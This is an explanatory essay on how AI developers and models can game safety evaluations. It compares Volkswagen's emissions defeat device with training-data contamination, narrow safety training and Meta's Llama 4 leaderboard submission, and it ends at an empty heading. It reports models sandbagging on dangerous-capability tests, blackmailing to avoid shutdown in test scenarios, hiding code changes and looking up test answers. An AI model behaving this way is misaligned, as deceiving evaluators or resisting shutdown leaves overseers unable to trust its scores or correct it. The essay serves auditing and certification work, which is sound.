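# How AI developers can game safety evaluations and watermark checks, and what that means for certification

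## Safety tests, watermark checks and what it means to game them

Companies that train AI models increasingly have to show others that the models have certain properties, such as that a chatbot will not help someone make a weapon, or that readers can later recognise its text as machine-made. Nobody can see these properties by inspecting the model directly, because a large language model is a file of many billions of unlabelled numbers, called weights. Regulators, customers and the companies therefore rely on checks that produce a score, and they treat a good score as evidence of the property. Gaming a check means improving the score without improving the property.

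A behavioural test gives a model inputs and scores what it says or does. In a refusal test, for example, the builder writes a few hundred requests that a model should refuse, such as ones for help with a poison or a fraud. A program sends each request to the model, and a grader (a person or a second model) marks each answer as a refusal or as help. The score is the share of requests refused, and a requirement might set the pass mark at 95%.

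A watermark check tests whether a detector can identify a model's output by its watermark, a hidden statistical signal that the provider adds as the model generates content. In text, the provider usually does this by nudging the choice of words according to a secret key. The detector, which normally needs that key, scores a passage for the signal and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. An auditor might run the detector on a thousand passages from the model and find that it flags 980, a true-positive rate of 98%. The auditor would also run it on human-written text to measure the false-positive rate.

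These checks are less independent of developers than the word "test" suggests. University researchers, government institutes and developers all write refusal tests, and many publish the questions so that others can repeat the work. The developer often runs the test on its own model and sees the results first. Any outside auditor may have access only to the interface that customers use, and the public mostly sees a single figure in a release document. Developers have even more control over watermark checks. The developer usually builds both the marking system and the detector and keeps the key, so an outsider may have to ask the developer to run the check.

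Nearly everyone involved gains something when a system passes. The developer gets permission to sell it, or a claim to use in its marketing. The auditor finishes a job and may keep the client, and the regulator can show that it has done its duty. Users benefit only if the score reflects the property being tested, and they are the least able to check whether it does.

Gaming matters more under certification, because a certificate turns the score into a formal statement that the system meets a requirement. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing the most capable models the way aircraft are approved. The regulator would list the requirements, the developer would plan a set of experiments to meet each one, and the results would be verified before release. This division of labour is reasonable because the developer knows its model best, but it also lets the party with the most to gain from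 a pass help design the tests.

### The Volkswagen device

Car makers have worked under a similar arrangement for decades, and they provide the best-documented case of gaming. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its application must include results from published federal test procedures. Volkswagen described how it gamed this system in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017. In 2006 its engineers were designing a new diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that the company could not meet the coming US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx, a harmful pollutant) and still sell enough cars, so the engineers wrote software to detect when a car was being tested.

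The test was not especially hard to recognise. It takes place on a dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car still while its wheels turn, and the driver follows a fixed profile of speed over time. The main US cycle is public, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the mechanism from the firmware of the engine's control computer and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had shared. They divide a defeat device into a monitor, which checks whether conditions rule out a test, and a part that changes the car's behaviour when they do.

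The monitor in Volkswagen's firmware was called the "acoustic condition". When the engine started, it checked whether air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within limits wide enough to include most ordinary starts as well. If they were, the car began in its clean mode. The software then tracked time and distance. Later versions compared these with up to seven profiles, each setting upper and lower bounds on the distance the car should have covered by a given time. Several profiles closely matched official test cycles. Once the car was outside all the profiles, the software switched to road mode.

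Road mode could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas that went back into the engine. Recirculating more exhaust lowers NOx but produces more soot, so keeping NOx low this way all the time would have loaded the particulate filter faster.

This early design assumed the car was being tested until the way it was driven showed otherwise. At first, mistaking an ordinary trip for a test did little harm because the car merely ran clean, whereas mistaking a test for an ordinary trip would have meant failing it. By 2012, however, hardware was breaking in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode for too long. They changed the software to start the cars in road mode and added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Existing owners received the change as a software update. Volkswagen employees told regulators and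 customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

The discovery was almost accidental. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesels could achieve low NOx emissions. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars sold under the stricter American rules, for about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable analysers to three cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit when tested on a dynamometer at the California regulator's laboratory. The study named no makers and confined its conclusions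 to the three cars. The following year, the university's news service, WVU Today, identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The university and the regulators had only black-box access to the software, meaning they could choose the inputs and measure the outputs but could not see the code. Contag and colleagues blame the evasion on black-box testing together with a public, standardised procedure. That seems right, but the two caused different problems. The on-road measurements were also black-box, yet they revealed the gap between road and laboratory emissions because the researchers measured the exhaust under conditions that the software did not treat as a test. Black-box access could not reveal the reason for that gap. Volkswagen employees gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, including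 driving patterns and unspecified technical issues. In August 2015 one employee disobeyed instructions and told the California regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. A formal admission followed on 3 September.

The Department of Justice statement lists about 585,000 affected cars in the United States, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000. The EPA page also reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue* gives a worldwide total of around eleven million vehicles. The company's penalties and settlements totaled billions of dollars.

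### Ferrara's definition for AI systems

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the idea to AI, defining a defeat device only by what a model does, not by what anyone intended. The definition uses a model M, the inputs M receives during evaluation and in deployment, and the test's stated pass criterion, φ_stated. The model has a defeat device if some measurable property of the input, π, meets three conditions.

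- **Discriminator:** P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π). The property is more common under test than in ordinary use, or less common, so it carries information about which of the two is going on.
- **Concealed swap:** M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0). The model's outputs differ systematically depending on whether the property is present, and neither the model nor its operator has declared the property as a trigger.
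- **Gap:** E_eval[φ_stated(M)] − E_deploy[φ_stated(M)] ≥ Δ > 0. The average score on the test's own criterion is higher under test than in use, by at least some margin Δ.

Suppose a model refuses 96% of harmful requests when they are worded as in a published test, but 70% when customers ask for the same things in their own words. If the wording causes this 26-percentage-point gap and nobody has declared it, the model meets all three conditions.

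Ferrara distinguishes a test's stated criterion, the score it computes, from its intended criterion, the property it is meant to establish. Volkswagen's cars met the stated criterion but defeated the intended one. In a refusal test, the stated criterion is the share of listed requests refused, and the intended criterion is that people who want to do harm get no useful help. In a watermark check, the stated criterion is that the detector flags enough of the sample, and the intended criterion is that people can recognise the provider's output wherever they find it. A sample from one product may be weak evidence of that.

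Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, falls inside the definition even though the formula requires a higher score under test. Some tests measure whether a model has a dangerous capability, and a low mark on them clears the model for release. In such cases, Ferrara takes the stated criterion to be approval for deployment, so a poor performance counts as a favourable result. The discriminator is whatever marks a question as part of a capability test, and the swap is the hidden drop in performance. Ferrara's example is an experiment in which two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, underperformed selectively on dangerous-capability questions while keeping their general competence.

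A refusal does not count as gaming if the reply gives the reason as the request looking like a safety probe. The trigger is disclosed, so the change in behaviour is not concealed. The refusal also creates no favourable gap between testing and deployment, since the operator wants the model to refuse such requests from customers too.

Ferrara gives disclosure more weight than car law does. American manufacturers must list and justify every device that adjusts the emission controls, but the EPA can still class a listed device as a defeat device if it weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. ICCT (2016) describes the European exemptions as effectively identical to the American ones. Ferrara's summary of the law also says that a defeat device must detect the test, which the law does not require. ICCT (2019) defines a defeat device in plain terms as any change that raises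 emissions outside the test cycle in conditions that drivers normally encounter, unless it is needed for cold starts, safety or engine protection.

The difference matters in practice. Contag and colleagues found what they regard as a defeat device in the Fiat 500X that relied only on a timer. The car began cleaning out its NOx trap less often 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a bench test, which may be literally true of a timer. Ferrara's formulas would probably catch the timer, since long drives are more common on the road than in the laboratory. They would miss an AI developer who disclosed in a footnote that its model ran with stricter safety settings during the test, though under the legal pattern that developer would still have to explain why.

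Ferrara also excludes ordinary distribution shift, where a model does worse on inputs unlike those it saw in training. For example, a model might refuse reliably in English and much less reliably in Yoruba, but be tested only in English. Ferrara's reason for excluding such cases is that the change in behaviour doesn't depend on any property of the input. This is hard to reconcile with the formulas. Language is a measurable property of the input, it differs between test and use, and the model's behaviour depends on it. Nobody has declared this dependence, perhaps because nobody looked for it, and the test score comes out too high. All three conditions therefore hold as written. The formulas leave out what separates this model from Volkswagen's software, which behaved differently under test *because* doing so produced a pass.

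Accidental contamination exposes the same weakness. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, have got into a model's training data. This can happen without the developer knowing, because developers train on enormous quantities of web text, which can include published tests. The model then does better on questions it has memorised than on new ones of equal difficulty. Ferrara counts this as a defeat device, with memorisation as an implicit discriminator, and labels its origin "Engineered (incidental)".

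The label is uncomfortable, especially because the paper uses the term "defeat device" partly for its legal force, and in emissions law the term denotes a violation. A developer with a careless data filter has not done what Volkswagen did, and "concealed" is a strange word for something nobody knew about. It seems better to treat the three conditions as a screen. If a model meets them, an auditor should not take its score at face value, but would need separate evidence to decide whether anyone did something wrong.

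That evidence is harder to get from a language model than from a car. Contag and colleagues searched car firmware for the time-and-distance curves and found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 images. An auditor with a model's weights has no such curves to look for. Ferrara concedes that only mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, could identify the discriminator, and that it is the least mature of the available methods for models of commercial size.

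### What can cause the gap

Even when everyone is honest, there is some pressure towards a gap between test scores and actual safety. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A refusal rate may track safety quite well while nobody is trying to raise it. Once a release depends on it, engineers will try to raise it, and the easiest way, such as refusing anything that mentions poison, may not make the model any safer. Ferrara sees the same pressure across the field, since developers adjust each new model to raise its scores on the best-known tests.

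Performance in tests and in use can differ because the developer deliberately games the test, because a model learns to game it without anyone asking, or because of honest measurement error. Volkswagen is a clear case of deliberate gaming because the intent is documented. According to the Department of Justice statement, a supervisor at a November 2006 meeting heard what the device was for, decided to go ahead, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, two supervisors each told engineers to destroy the document that explained how it worked.

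The same behaviour can arise without such a meeting. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) compares the Volkswagen case with an experiment on evolving computer programs, in which a safety test was supposed to eliminate the variants that copied themselves fastest. The surviving variants copied slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time. Nobody had programmed them to do this. By removing every fast copier it could detect, the test selected for fast copiers that escaped detection. The paper calls both cases "cheating the safety test", which is a fair description of the behaviour but does not address who is responsible for it.

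Honest error is probably more common than gaming. A grader may mistake a polite evasion for help, or the test requests may not resemble what people really ask. Chance alone can also let a model pass when it falls short of the mark. If a model's true refusal rate is 94%, the pass mark is 95% and the test has 300 requests, the model will still pass more than one time in four. The emissions study also found a gap between results that has no clear cause. The third car, from another maker, met the NOx limit on most routes but exceeded it by a factor of about ten on hilly rural roads. Thompson and colleagues could measure the excess but could not tell from their data whether it came from a calibration choice, a physical limit of the exhaust system, or something worse.

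The causes can look the same from outside, so an auditor needs internal messages, code or training records to tell them apart. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A fine may deter a developer from cheating, but it doesn't help an auditor whose sample was too small. Gaming that a model learned by itself is hard to treat in law, because no operator installed it, yet the developer ran the training and sells the model. Ferrara leaves open how the law should handle this case. The classification can also change with what the developer knows. A developer that accidentally contaminates its training data with test questions has made an error, but if it finds them and keeps advertising the score, the gaming has become deliberate.

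## Training a model on the tests it will face

Training can prepare a model for a particular test in four ways. The training data can include the test items themselves, reworded versions of them, or new items in the same format. The developer can also leave out all such items and keep adjusting the training until the model passes. Test items and reworded versions often get into the data by accident. Developers usually train on the format or adjust the training towards a pass deliberately, though doing so is often legitimate.

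### Copies and rewordings of test items

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, measured how much leaked test material can raise a model's score. They gave four small models extra training on material from a set of benchmarks, which are published tests with a standard way of scoring. One of these was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights), scored 43% on MMLU before the extra training. Training on the practice questions that accompany the exam raised this to 52%. Adding practice questions from the other benchmarks, along with the exact instructions that the tests use, raised it to 56%. Including the test questions as well raised it to 96%. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 75% after training on leaked material, higher than the 64.5% scored by an earlier Meta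 model with 65 billion parameters and no leaked material.

The extra training also worsened performance on other tests. When LLaMA-2's extra training used only the MMLU practice questions, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 13% to 2%.

Once a model has trained on exact copies of test items, its score on those items mostly measures recall. The rest of the test can still be informative if the auditor knows which items leaked. Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for long runs of text that match a test item. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

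This kind of search misses reworded test items. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on test items that another model had reworded without changing the meaning. Text matching did not flag the reworded items. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A related model for programming rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, scored 67.0%.

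Both experiments were extreme, since the models were trained on little besides test material and, in the MMLU case, Yang and colleagues repeated it 16 times. But reworded test items also turn up in real training data unintentionally. In the same paper, they found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in a public dataset generated by GPT-3.5.

The most thorough recent search is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items from which a model could learn all it needs to solve a given test item. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming tests. The best of the standard filters they tried removed 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found word-for-word copies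 of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in the data for a late stage of training. The Olmo team has since fixed this. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that they could find the problem only because the team was unusually open, and that it would be unfair to assume that more secretive developers have cleaner data.

Their other result is more troubling for auditors. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test built on short stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to about 86%, as much as on the half with duplicates. Accuracy on a related test of detective puzzles did not change, but the model was close to guessing on that test, so this is only weak evidence that the skill failed to transfer. The researchers then trained three models with four duplicates of an item per 10,000 training examples, a rate they considered realistic. Accuracy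 on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 percentage points higher than with clean training.

Results varied between benchmarks. Training on reworded logic puzzles barely helped and sometimes hurt, while training on duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program. Still, the MuSR result means that a score can be inflated even on items that never leaked, in which case the score measures skill at one benchmark's style of problem.

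### When contamination fades

There is good evidence that some leaked test questions eventually stop raising scores. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on data in which they had planted benchmark questions between 4 and 144 times. They compared the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on similar questions kept out of the data. They measured the amount of training against the "Chinchilla" amount, roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) of text for each parameter. At that amount, planting a question four times raised the accuracy of a model with 774 million parameters by about 15 points.

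The advantage shrank with more training on clean text. In one run, the researchers planted the questions early in the training of a very small model, then kept training it for another five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, even 144 copies made no measurable difference to accuracy. They saw the same pattern in OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model. Four copies raised its accuracy by 17 points, but 87% of this gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about two points. Many developers now train well past the Chinchilla amount, so the result applies to a lot of current models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, though a small effect from 144 copies survived, which the paper attributes to differences between the groups of questions.

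However, forgetting requires a long stretch of fresh text after the leak. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, copies spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, and a model has no time to forget copies that arrive near the end. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo's data arrived late in this way. An auditor should therefore worry much less about test answers on an old web page than about the same answers in last month's fine-tuning data. Larger models also gained more from the same leak. With a fixed amount of text, four copies raised the score of a model with 124 million parameters by 5 points and that of a model with 1.6 billion by 20.

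### New items in the same format, and tuning towards a pass

A developer can also write or collect new questions that resemble those in the test, then train the model on them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons. Among 56 models, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K for the same amount of computing. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or maths problems, the newer models' lead shrank to about half a point.

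A second check suggests that the newer models' advantage did not come from memorised answers. They had no advantage on two other benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

After a model is trained on the type of question a test uses, its score measures real ability at those questions, including familiarity with their format. That may be all a buyer needs if the intended use resembles the test. But the score is a poor basis for concluding that one model is generally more capable or safer than another.

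A developer can tune a model to pass a test without training it on anything that resembles the test items. The developer runs the test, changes the training, and keeps the change if the score improves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, because the benchmark "leaks information into model development decisions". *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same held-out test among the main ways test information reaches a model. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text partly based on benchmark results.

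One or two rounds of this do little harm. After many rounds, the score reflects both real improvement and how well the training recipe suits those particular items, in unknown proportion. An auditor who searches the training data will find no sign of this, and rarely knows how many rounds there were.

### Training on safety tests

Most of the experiments above concern knowledge, maths or code. Refusal tests should be easier to fit, because the right answer is the same for every item. A model can pass by learning what the requests in the test sound like. Public tests make this easier. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that two popular ones, AdvBench and HarmBench, are full of overtly alarming wording that people with bad intentions seldom use.

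Researchers who propose new defences often test them on material from the same source as the training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in a story or false pretext to get past a model's refusals. It uses 100 HarmBench requests for training and 100 others from the same set, in the same format, for testing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) fits its method on about 60% of the prompts in each public test and reports results on the remaining 40%. Both papers keep their training and test prompts separate, which rules out simple memorising, but their results cannot show whether the defence works on requests from outside the benchmark.

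The best evidence on this question comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers had built a test in which a model works as an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation and can pursue its goal by unethical means. In one scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. For *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that declined to use such means.

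Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. A first attempt lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every training example showed an assistant behaving well. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder for them to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

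Training data that looked less like the test worked better. In these examples a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. About 3 million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the wider audit.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the imitation scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorts to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is less conclusive than the experiment. In a follow-up, Anthropic reported that agents still misbehaved in new simulated settings, for example by altering records or hiding a change to code.

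### Repairing the behaviour or fitting the test

A developer can still reasonably train a model against a failure that a test has revealed, since people test models in large part to find failures and fix them. A developer that knew its model blackmailed people and did nothing would deserve more criticism than one that trained too narrowly. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to one jailbreak, but object to it when the test is a proxy for a much broader failing.

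This suggests treating a gain as a repair if it carries over to items that the developer has neither trained on nor tuned against, and if those items cover as wide a range of situations as the claim does. Fresh examples of the same jailbreak are enough to support "the model now resists this jailbreak", but not "the model will not harm people to reach its goals". The gain from Anthropic's imitation scenarios would have passed a check that used only fresh examples of the same kind, since the model improved on test scenarios that were not in its training data.

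Deciding how different the new items should be takes judgement. *GDPevo* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a benchmark for agents that learn from experience. If the test tasks are too close to the training tasks, an agent may improve only by reusing a template. If the two are unrelated, evaluators can infer little about the agent from a lack of improvement. For a safety claim, the useful items involve the same underlying harm as the original items but differ in wording, setting and type of task.

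Suppose three developers each have a model that refuses 80% of the 400 harmful requests in a public test. An auditor holds two unpublished sets of 400 requests. One follows the same specification as the public test. The other places similar harms in long conversations and office tasks. The auditor scores each model before and after its developer's safety training, with these invented results:

| Model | Public test | Unpublished, same kind | Unpublished, different kind |
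|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before training | 80% | 79% | 72% |
| A, after training | 98% | 81% | 73% |
| B, after training | 98% | 96% | 74% |
| C, after training | 95% | 93% | 88% |

Model A gained 18 points on the public test but only 2 on new requests of the same kind. With 400 requests, chance can shift a result by about four points, so even the 2-point gain may be due to chance. Its developer has fitted the model to the test items. Model B kept 17 of its 18 points on new requests of the same kind but gained only 2 on the others, which supports a claim of improvement only for that kind of request. Model C has the lowest public score of the three but by far the best evidence of a general repair, because it gained 15 points on the public test and 14 and 16 on the unpublished sets.

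Model B scored 24 points lower on the most different requests than on the public test, but 8 points of that gap existed before training because those requests were harder. Without the scores from before training, the auditor might blame the whole gap on fitting.

The auditor should also include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score 100% in every column. *Safety Direction Adapter* measures excessive refusal separately for this reason. Results also depend on the grader. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored 13 models' answers to the prompts from five harm benchmarks, using each benchmark's grading method in turn. The best and worst models kept their places, but the ranking of fine-tuned models changed substantially across combinations of prompts and grading method. A repair should therefore also hold up under a different grader.

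### Private and rotating test sets

The auditor in this example could tell the three cases apart only because the developers had not seen the unpublished requests. It is difficult to keep them unseen. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could read every question the auditor sends. Each score the auditor reports also reveals a little about the set, so a developer that can submit repeatedly may end up with a model tuned to questions the developer has never read. An auditor can limit the number of attempts and disclose less detail, but the set will still eventually stop being a reliable test.

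Leaks can also happen at well-intentioned companies. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that developers can easily put training pressure on properties they meant to hold out, which can make their evaluations badly misleading.

The usual remedy is to replace the test items regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which proposes renewable safety benchmarks, treats such a benchmark as a list of harmful goals, each paired with a prompt meant to get past the model's safeguards. A maintainer could keep the goals and replace the prompts, which takes little work, but a developer could still train on the goals. New items must also be about as hard as the old ones, or a pass won't mean the same thing from year to year.

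Yang and colleagues recommend new exams that are used only once. Mathematics competitions already work this way. According to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a blog post about an Anthropic release, the 2026 US mathematical olympiad opened after Claude Opus 4.8's training data cutoff, so the model's score of 96.7 could not come from leaked questions. The model may have trained on past olympiads, as human contestants do.

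New test questions don't remove the advantage of knowing the format. To detect that advantage, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already does clearly better than guessing. A gain on the first benchmark but not the second is a warning sign. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before testing. This works for comparing models, but the tester must be able to train them. The practice also changes the models, so the results no longer describe the versions customers use.

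Finally, a model with internet access can find answers during the test itself. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched test records at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In at least 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of public security challenges, a model succeeded by looking up the solution.

### Statistical tests for contamination

An auditor who suspects that a model was trained on a benchmark may be able to prove it without seeing the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a published benchmark is normally a file with its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that was never trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model trained on it many times may do so because it has memorised the sequence.

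The auditor needs the log-probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, which is a measure of how expected the text is. The method splits the benchmark into pieces, 50 in the main experiments, and computes for each piece *i*:

s_i = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

If the model has not seen the file, these differences should average zero. The auditor sets a false-alarm rate in advance and uses a standard statistical test (a *t*-test) to check whether the average is higher than chance would explain. At a threshold of 0.001, the test would wrongly flag a benchmark the model has not seen about once in a thousand tries.

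To test the method's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data in which they had planted ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The method reliably caught the sets that appeared at least ten times and sometimes caught one that appeared only twice. It found little sign of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the method on several models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged most of them, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, for contamination with tests in languages other than English.

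A flag from this method is strong evidence that the model was trained on the test file. It does not show how much the score rose, and Bordt and colleagues' findings are a reason not to assume a large rise. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that the model was not trained on the test. The method looks for a memorised order of test items, so it can miss training on reworded items scattered through a large dataset or on new questions in the same format. It also needs log-probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Oren and colleagues designed the method to detect accidental leaks and do not expect it to catch a developer who is hiding one.

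Other methods look for signs that a model has memorised individual test items, such as unusual confidence in them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried ten of these methods on models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some worked reasonably well just after the contamination, but further reinforcement learning, a normal stage in building such models, weakened the signal while most of the inflated score remained. This is worse for an auditor than if neither had faded, because the score is still inflated but the contamination is harder to detect. Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, had found that continued training on fresh text removed the advantage itself.

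### What developers disclose

Because outsiders can detect so little, they rely heavily on what developers report. Some developers have disclosed for years that test items leaked into their training data. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data, and Meta reported that over 10% of MMLU's test items were highly contaminated for Llama 2. Bordt and colleagues note Meta's estimate that overlap might have added up to 14 points to Llama 3's score on one benchmark.

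Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's testing at release, includes a section on decontamination, the removal of test items from training data. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published procedure, it removed less than 1% of the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks all 1,535 of its training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic accepted that some leakage was inevitable and had a second model compare each coding answer with the reference solution to estimate how likely Mythos Preview was to have memorised it.

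These disclosures mostly concern ability tests and copied items. For a safety test, a certifier also needs to know whether the developer trained on imitations of the test and how often it ran the test during development. *Teaching Claude Why* discloses the first of these for two released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both blackmail at a rate of about zero in Anthropic's test, but only Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios built to resemble it. A certifier could not learn this from the scores alone.

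## Choosing which version to test and which score to report

A developer can raise a published score without training on anything that resembles the test. It can submit one version of a model for testing and release another, or it can have many versions tested and publish only the best result. Either way, the score poorly describes the model that people get. Meta did both in early 2025, while preparing to release its Llama 4 models.

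### Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses the results of these contests, called battles, to calculate a score for each model, similar to a chess player's Elo rating.

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and let anyone download the weights. Meta's release announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives Maverick's LMArena score as 1417 and attributes it to "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick second on the site, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

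Researchers who read Meta's documentation then noticed that the experimental version was not the one they could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's fine print described the LMArena version as "optimized for conversationality", a detail that TechCrunch reported first.

LMArena responded within days in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). It said that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. In those battles, the experimental version consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, which The Decoder (2025) took as a sign that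 Meta had tuned it for the benchmark.

The downloadable version did much worse. AiNews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that puts it in 32nd place.

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test sets.

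LMSYS (2024), the group behind LMArena, had published a policy limiting the public leaderboard to models that third parties could use, whether by downloading them or through a public interface or service. On a plain reading, the policy ruled out Meta's experimental version. Willison complained to The Verge: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on." The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, but the policy makes that debatable. LMArena shares the blame for listing the experimental version.

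Ferrara classes the case as a defeat device with a metadata trigger, because queries from LMArena went to one model and the public got another. The case fits the definition less well than the paper suggests, since Ferrara requires the swap to be concealed and Meta had mentioned the experimental version in the same sentence as the score. This seems to be more a weakness in the requirement than a defence of Meta, because many readers would still have credited the released Maverick with 1417 points.

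Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter when he left the company. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand. However, Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted boosting its scores with unreleased versions, each tuned for specific tasks, which would mean the practice went beyond one leaderboard.

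Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy it updated on 30 April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the version it submits before release is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ, or if the developer doesn't release it within two weeks of the score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the developer must publicly commit to making the model generally available. These rules would have excluded Meta's submission if someone had checked it.

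### Private testing on the leaderboard

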